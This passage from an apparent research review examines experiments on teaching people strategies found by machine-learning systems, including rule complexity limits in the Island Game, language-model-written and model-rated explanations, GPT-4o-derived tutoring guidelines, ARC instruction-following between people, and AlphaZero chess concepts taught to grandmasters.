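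The main comparison covers 58 people recruited online, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The researchers selected them from a group of 90 because their first scores were close to the average.

| Moves needed to win | Statements in MIPlain's rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No clear effect |
| Two | 2 | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7 | Worse than learning alone (p = 0.005) |

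Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. Under the first, a rule does harm if it is too complex for people to learn in full. They measure its complexity by the number of possible rules of the same length:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of statements in the rule, m the number of templates a statement can follow, p the number of basic concepts, and j the largest number of conditions in a statement. For this game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so B = 32ⁿ. There are about a thousand possible rules with two statements, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The online participants' descriptions of their strategies rarely covered more than two statements' worth of the three-move rule, and those of a small group of students rarely covered more than four. The seven-statement rule was too complex for both groups, so people probably learned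 only part of it and applied that part badly.

The second limit is that a rule won't help if following it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. This would explain the result for one-move wins, where the explanation amounts to looking for a winning move.

The account is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it. The researchers estimated the first limit from the same participants whose scores it is meant to explain. Longer rules also came with harder positions, so length may not be the cause. A better test would teach the three-move win in a long and a short version, and leave the long rule on the screen for some participants. If the harm disappeared for them, the problem would be remembering the rule rather than understanding it.

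Few people could restate what they had been taught. Among online participants who had seen the explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins clearly stated the strategy, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. No description of a three-move win did. The questions disproportionately covered moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, which makes these figures look worse. Still, someone who has learned a task from a text may explain it poorly to the next person.

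### Explanations that language models rate highly

Members of the same group later found that teaching in a sequence of steps helped people rediscover merge sort, a method of putting a list in order. For both that study and the Island Game, researchers had written templates to turn the learned rules into ordinary language. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of templates.

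Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspect gates into two equal groups. With four suspect gates, a two-two split provides 1 bit of information and a one-three split provides 0.81 bits. Participants scored points based on how informative their chosen test was compared with the best available test.

A logic-learning system found the strategy, two language models interpreted its code, and a third wrote candidate explanations. Language models then rated these, and the researchers checked the top quarter for errors. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short ones written by experts. Everyone then answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a clog in water pipes, and five about finding a number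 in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions have the same structure as the circuit questions, so they test whether people learned the general strategy.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of question. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those with the models' explanations or no explanations. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and looked at several subgroups, so it is only a hint that shorter explanations work better.

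The ratings were also misleading. The judging models rated the long explanations higher than the researchers' older templates, including those that had successfully taught people the Island Game and merge sort. GPT-5.4 was similarly bad at picking the more useful of two agent skills. An experimenter who selects explanations by a model's rating may end up with text too long for a human reader.

### Guidelines drawn from expert tutors

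Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They tried to put expert maths tutors' unstated knowledge into words, using records of real tutoring chats that ended with a child's mistake. Each record had a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o read 320 of these records and listed the steps that experts seemed to follow.

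For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that others had built from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote two more sets of guidelines, one without seeing any chats and one based on the chats but limited to three steps. A fifth group got no guidelines.

The researchers recruited 100 people per group online, none of whom had tutored maths. They kept 456 after excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Everyone saw three example chats with expert replies, and those given guidelines also saw how two of the steps applied. Each person then replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the experts' average lead over the novices on these scores, and the retained share calculated from that lead.

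| Guidelines | Experts' lead | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, without the chats | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from the chats, in three steps | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, from the chats, in any format | −0.09 | 1.10 |

The experts' lead over untaught novices is only about 2.3 standard errors, so the shares are rough estimates. The 0.52-point difference between the last two rows is better established (p < 0.01).

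In this experiment, GPT-4o explains the experts' competence from observations of their work, so the result is not evidence that it can explain what it has learned itself. Some of the advice may also have come from GPT-4o rather than the experts. Its replies without guidelines scored on average only 0.04 points below theirs, on a scale that also counted how human the replies sounded.

Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can explain, and that a model can recover some of this unstated knowledge from their behaviour. Another possible explanation is the format of the guidelines. When GPT-4o had to use three steps, its guidelines were no better than the experts' framework, even though it had read the same chats. The experts might also have produced a better guide if someone had asked them for a list of practical tips.

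Most of the advantage was in caring, where novices with GPT-4o's best guidelines scored 0.82 points higher than those with the experts' framework. The difference in usefulness was about 0.2 points and could be due to chance. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps was to acknowledge the student's effort, while the experts' framework listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. About 60 per cent of replies from the group with the best guidelines opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", against about 40 per cent from the group whose guidelines GPT-4o wrote without the chats.

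Advice like this doesn't require expert chats. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, as the recipient, general tutoring tips from two college websites, which raised the overall quality of its replies about as much as the guidelines did. The guidelines improved usefulness more, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but one set of tips improved caring more. Nobody tested the tips on human novices. Since the novices' advantage over the experts' framework was mainly in caring, ordinary tips might have helped them as much.

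Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies to check the scoring. Their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (rank correlation 0.79) and less well for usefulness (0.54). The scores measure the quality of the replies, not whether any child learned from them. The novices wrote their replies right after training, so it isn't known how long the improvement lasted.

### How well people instruct each other

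Instructions written by people are a useful standard for a model's. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had people explain 400 puzzles from ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. A *describer* saw the examples and wrote instructions, and a *builder* then had to produce the right output for a new grid using only that text. The final analysis included 323 people, who earned a bonus for each success.

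Describers also had to solve the puzzle themselves. About 75 per cent did, and the researchers discarded the other descriptions, so the source's score is 100 per cent. Builders succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. A builder with neither examples nor instructions would almost never draw the right grid, so the untaught baseline is close to 0 and the retained share is about 0.5. Builders could reread the text as they worked, so this share measures how much the text helps people while they can read it.

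The better-known figure from this work is that people successfully communicated 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88 per cent, counting a puzzle if at least one builder succeeded with at least one description. Describers could also read earlier descriptions that had passed the check. The 88 per cent figure is a good estimate of how many puzzles can be explained in words, but the 50 per cent figure is the right comparison for a model that writes one explanation for one reader.

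The machine recipients did much worse. The researchers built a system that searched for a program to carry out the instructions, using 103 basic operations. They tested it on 183 puzzles that people had successfully explained.

| What the system received | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 1 of 183 |
| Examples alone | 18 of 183 |
| Both, with extra training on made-up instructions | 22 of 183 |

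This system dates from 2021, and current language models would surely follow the instructions far better, but the reason it failed still matters for anyone who translates an explanation into code. In a sample of 532 phrases from successful descriptions, commands were about as common as phrases about what kind of thing to look for or how to check the result. People used the latter kind of phrase to interpret ambiguous commands, but the system treated the text as a list of operations. A source writing for people should be free to include such checks.

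### Chess positions in place of rules

Some competence may be easier to show than to describe. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. AlphaZero doesn't write explanations, so the researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that seemed to represent chess concepts. They kept only the concepts that another AI could learn and picked positions to illustrate each one.

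Four grandmasters studied these positions without any written rules and became better at solving other positions that involved the same concepts. Schut and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid inventing words for ideas that chess players have never named.

Even if the retained share for written rules is low, people may therefore still be able to learn the source's skill, because the rules may leave out something that well-chosen examples would convey. But this experiment can't show that positions teach better than text, because no grandmaster received the same concepts in writing. Grandmasters also bring years of experience to each position, and a beginner might learn nothing from the same set.

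A direct comparison would give groups of similar players written rules, selected positions, or both, then take the material away and test them all on new positions. Another group should study the same number of positions picked at random, to show how much of the improvement came from the choice of positions.
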